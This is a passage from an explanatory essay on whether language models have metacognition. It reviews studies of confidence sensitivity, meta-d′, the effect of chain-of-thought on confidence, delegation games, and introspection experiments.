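Sensitivity is the better test of metacognition, because a model can be well calibrated just by giving its average score as its confidence on every question. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that a confidence score is misleading when calibration is poor and uninformative when sensitivity is zero.

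Real models also show this difference. In a test of medical diagnosis, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an accuracy of 93.5%, an average confidence of 78.4% and an AUROC of 0.876. The model was underconfident overall but distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Its errors clustered in cases with moderate, conflicting evidence, where it was overconfident.

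### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task. Researchers can correct for this with signal detection theory, the source of the d′ used in the n-back test.

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and it calls 77% of the true ones true (its hit rate) and 23% of the false ones true (its false-alarm rate). Its d′ is then about 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5.

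Meta-d′ measures the model's confidence ratings on the same scale. Imagine an ideal observer whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind its answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ this observer would need for its ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's ratings do. Suppose it is 0.9. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.9 gets about 67% of the statements right. So the model answers like an observer who is right 77% of the time, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 67% of the time. The ratio of the two measures, often called the M-ratio, is

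meta-d′ / d′ = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6

A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind its answers. A lower ratio means they reflect only some of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more evidence after it answers, for example by noticing a contradiction.

With a d′ of 1.5, this model would have an AUROC of about 0.73 if its confidence ratings made full use of the evidence, but its AUROC is about 0.65. A weaker model with a d′ and a meta-d′ of 0.9 would also have an AUROC of 0.65, but its M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) would be 1. It makes more mistakes, but its confidence is as informative as its ability allows. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked them in opposite orders.

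The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a number or use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The survey reports M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities and 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence, though these come from different studies. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) also reports that token probabilities are usually more sensitive. One reason may be that models use few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios.

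Most studies of chain of thought report AUROC rather than the M-ratio, so an apparent gain in self-knowledge may partly reflect better answers. Multiple-choice tests add another problem, because a model can't distinguish a lucky guess from a wrong one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives a formula for the highest possible AUROC. If a model has accuracy a, guessing would give accuracy c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers, and the limit is

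K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, K is 0.6 and the limit is 0.93. If written steps raise accuracy to 90%, the limit rises to 0.98, even if the model's self-knowledge stays the same.

### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six datasets and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

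The results on factual questions are the most useful because reasoning had little effect on accuracy there. On one set of these questions, the reasoning version of the Chinese model GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Most of these pairs also differ in their training. Qwen3 should allow a cleaner comparison, because users can turn its reasoning on and off. Its AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 0.650 without reasoning and 0.807 with it. However, the paper's scores for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for QwQ, a separate model, on all six datasets, so one model's scores may have been copied by mistake.

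Yoon and colleagues also tested prompting alone by giving three non-reasoning models three examples of a reasoning model's "slow thinking", in which it considers alternatives and goes back over its reasoning. The models' AUROC on TriviaQA rose clearly, while their accuracy hardly changed.

| Model | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
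| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.714 | 0.784 | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.631 | 0.796 | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.712 | 0.798 | 72.8% | 70.8% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect. When the researchers interrupted models at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating, the reasoning models' ratings became steadily more accurate as the chain of thought went on. The non-reasoning models' ratings did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

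To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the team edited the chains of a distilled version of R1 and had the model rate its confidence again. Its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.782 with the full chain to 0.763 when they removed the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, and to 0.734 when they instead removed the alternatives and changes of direction. Considering other possible answers therefore helped more than writing about confidence. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but raised its AUROC to 0.837.

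### Confidence that another reader can recover

Podolak and Verma (2025) suggest in *Read Your Own Mind* that chain-of-thought gives a model a record of the answers it rejected, which it can use to rate its confidence. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might consider Sydney and Melbourne before it settles on Canberra. It can then lower its confidence if the rejected answers seemed plausible.

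The same distilled version of R1 answered 270 questions. When it answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.80. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

The researchers then gave the chain of thought to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict R1's answer from the text. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about that answer predicted R1's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as well as R1's own confidence (0.851).

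Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and can only summarize the possibilities it has written down. This goes too far, because a model may contain a signal that it fails to report. The two sets of ratings also correlated at only 0.57, so the models may have judged the text differently. But the experiment shows that most of the useful information was available to any reader of the chain. The text served as a record of evidence about the answer, which is a form of memory, and the model could use it without special access to its own states.

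### Evidence that reasoning makes confidence less informative

In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 17 models. Larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some model families the smallest model was best at this. The researchers attribute this to long, deterministic chains of thought, which raise accuracy but make it harder for a model to evaluate its answer. Small models trained on the chains of large ones also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which supports the explanation because their size had not changed.

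Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that all the tasks involved manipulating digits. A chain that follows a fixed procedure ends in one result and may never mention an alternative. This could explain part of the disagreement with Yoon and colleagues, whose models went through several possible answers to a trivia question.

The type of task can't explain all of it, though. *Thinking Mode Induces Confidence Compression in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also used TriviaQA, with 2,000 questions and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC of all three, by 0.231 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities. Once a chain has ended with "so it must be Canberra", the model will assign a very high probability to "Canberra", just as it would to "Sydney" if the chain had ended with that instead. Reasoning reduced the variance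 of the log probabilities to 16% of its previous level, which left little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An earlier study, *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), found that writing out the reasoning made models more confident, especially when they were wrong. Stated confidence can avoid this problem, because a model can still write "60%" after choosing an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, warns that stated confidence and token probabilities don't measure the same thing.

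A network can contain information about its errors that neither its words nor its token probabilities reveal. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal vectors, to detect errors in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B. The probes worked almost equally well on the model's reasoning and non-reasoning versions. But in the reasoning version, a measure of uncertainty based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.308, well below the chance level of 0.5, because the model's token choices tended to look more certain in faulty solutions than in correct ones.

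Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that this works slightly better with reasoning turned off. For a 32-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar types of problem, the AUROC was 0.893 without reasoning and 0.830 with it, but this advantage was not consistent across individual datasets.

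Training for reasoning may affect self-knowledge differently in different fields. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to two versions of the same size, one trained on reasoning examples and the other given reinforcement learning as well.

| | Ordinary model | Trained on reasoning examples | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
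| AUROC, competition mathematics | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| AUROC, SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |
| Factual questions left unanswered | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from better answers, because accuracy rose from about 10% to more than 50%. On factual questions, the reasoning models almost never declined to answer but were hardly more accurate than the ordinary model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that smaller reasoning models may have become less aware of the limits of their knowledge. The models may instead be less willing to say "I don't know", which would be a failure of control rather than monitoring.

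The effect of written reasoning on self-knowledge therefore varies. The best evidence for a benefit comes from the confidence that models state after considering alternatives. The evidence for harm comes mainly from token probabilities and digit tasks. Nearly all of it comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Predicting success before the work is finished

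Rating a finished answer is different from predicting success at a task before attempting it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this kind of prediction in three experiments. In one, models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve.

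In another experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. For each job it accepted, it earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. On average, it would earn 50 cents per offer with perfect self-knowledge and nothing if it accepted every job.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gradually became more cautious and accepted only about half the jobs, which raised its profits, but it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most offers and earned almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic, so the problem was mainly in what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, not control.

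The researchers had turned reasoning off in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. They allowed it in the third, which used 499 multi-step software problems. Ten models estimated their chances of success after each use of a tool, such as running a program. The four that used reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse. Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail. However, between its first and last estimates, one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, got significantly better at telling its successes from its failures.

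These results are compatible with Yoon and colleagues' findings. A chain of thought about a trivia question can include the main rival answers, but partway through a long software task, the model hasn't yet reached the steps where most of the possible mistakes could occur.

### Two games based on animal research

A model could give a plausible confidence rating without monitoring anything, because its training data shows which questions people find hard. Animals can't rate their confidence in words, so researchers let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for language models.

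In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can tell when it is unsure should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in a previous test. To rule out decisions based on how hard a question looks, Ackerman calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of visible features such as topic and length.

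Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between a model's earlier results and its decisions was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced the earlier results with how uncertain the model had been, as measured by its token probabilities, the highest correlation was almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better than older ones. However, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

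The models often used misleading cues. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models were almost always too reluctant to delegate, perhaps because of their training. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations of its decisions often contradicted one another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong, and has to choose another. It can't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have chosen. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". The score compares the two:

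(share changed after "wrong" − share changed after "lost") / (1 − share changed after "lost")

If a model changes 60% of its answers after "wrong" and 20% after "lost", it scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did well on both multiple-choice sets in ways that none of these strategies could explain. Other models did best in the Delegate Game, which suggests that knowing whether an answer will be right is a separate ability from knowing what the answer will be.

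Neither game requires a chain of thought. On multiple-choice questions, the models could reply with a single letter, and some succeeded in the Delegate Game even when they wrote only their decision to answer or delegate. Models seemed to do worse with reasoning turned on, but Ackerman warns that this may be an artifact of the measure, because reasoning made nearly all their answers look certain.

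### Reporting what happens inside the network

Other researchers have compared models' reports with measurements of their internal vectors. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) borrows the method of neurofeedback, in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model a series of sentences, each with a score computed from the model's vectors as it read the sentence. The model then had to predict the score of a new sentence, or to raise or lower it.

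According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, models with about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance on such tasks. They could report or control only a small part of their internal activity, and did better with more examples and a score that had a clear meaning.

Success on the prediction task has an alternative explanation. The vectors depend on the sentence, so a model could learn to predict the score from what the sentence means, as it would learn any other label. That would also explain why scores with a clear meaning were easier to predict. A model's ability to control the score while the sentence stays the same is harder to explain this way.

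In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested whether models could detect an internal state he had created. He added a vector representing a concept, such as "ocean", to the model's middle layers, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. This test relies on self-report, but the experimenter knows the right answer and the concept appears nowhere in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models, succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the most favorable settings.

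The added vector could make the word "ocean" more likely, so the model could say it without detecting the vector. The model's occasional reports of noticing something unusual before it named the concept are stronger evidence, because nothing about the ocean would suggest those words. Liu and colleagues describe the ability as fragile and sensitive to how developers train a model after its initial training on text.

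These experiments don't need a written chain of thought either. If they do measure metacognition, a model can have some without writing out any steps.

### The broad use of the word

Liu and colleagues define metacognition broadly enough to include any reflection on output, so that their survey can cover the many papers that use the word this way. They also warn against confusing metacognition with simple reflection.

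The best argument for the broad use is that people also regulate their thinking with explicit strategies they have learned. A student who writes "check the units" at the top of a page is managing her own thinking, even if her teacher told her to do it. The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* counts such written reminders as metacognitive skills and suggests that these reminders could substitute for people's more automatic skills if AI systems think faster or more cheaply.

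A broad definition can't distinguish useful checks from empty ones, however. R1's three needless rechecks of the robe problem count as reflection too.

Even this broad definition excludes much of what plain chain-of-thought prompting produces. In the worked solution about Leah's chocolates, every step is about the chocolates rather than the reasoning. Another response to the same prompt might include a correction, which would count as metacognition.

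### The sceptical view

Sceptics argue that language models have no metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text. Liu and colleagues describe this view without fully accepting it. A model can imitate the doubts and corrections in that text without monitoring anything, as DeepSeek's base model may have done when it wrote reflective phrases. Ackerman's results also give the sceptics some support, because a question's apparent difficulty often predicted models' decisions at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did.

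But children also learn from other people how to talk about their thoughts. And although the abilities models have shown are limited, some results are hard to explain as imitation alone. Lindsey chose which concept to inject, so the model could not have learned from its training text which one it was. GPT-4o reported random decision weights that it could not have learned from general text about people's preferences.

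Liu and colleagues also point out that metacognition doesn't necessarily require consciousness. Someone who denies that models have experiences can still accept that models monitor some of their internal states.

The sceptics' explanation is probably mostly right for plain chain-of-thought prompting. "Let's think step by step" leads a model to write the kind of worked solution found in its training data. Imitated steps can still serve as memory, as the altered carries in long multiplication showed.

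### The strict use

The strict definition of metacognition, from Nelson and Narens, requires monitoring that guides control. Its main advantage is that a model can clearly fail to meet it. It also shows which part has failed. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became better at deciding how many jobs to accept, but not at telling which ones it could do.

Steyvers and Peters take a middle position. They treat monitoring as measurable in both people and models, and report that larger models' confidence tends to be more informative. But they see important differences between the two, such as how far training and feedback can improve these abilities and whether improvements carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, although it could in principle operate in them.

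Inaccurate monitoring can still meet the strict definition, as it did for the students who stopped studying too early. This answers the objection that the definition demands too much because people often judge their own thinking badly.

Deciding what counts as a model's own state is harder. When R1 found that 240 differed from 720, it was comparing two numbers in its text. R1 was monitoring itself if the text counts as part of its thinking, but if only the vectors count, it was doing what any reader could do. Some researchers define introspection as knowledge that comes from internal states and isn't available to outside observers. By that definition, the confidence ratings in Podolak and Verma's experiment are weak evidence of introspection, because GPT-4o-mini could predict R1's mistakes almost as well from the text alone.

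Plain chain-of-thought prompting does not meet the strict standard for metacognition on either view of the text, because the user tells the model to write out steps and the model can do so whether or not it is uncertain. To show that a model was controlling its own reasoning, researchers would need to find a signal of uncertainty in the network, change it, and observe the model checking its work more or less often as a result.
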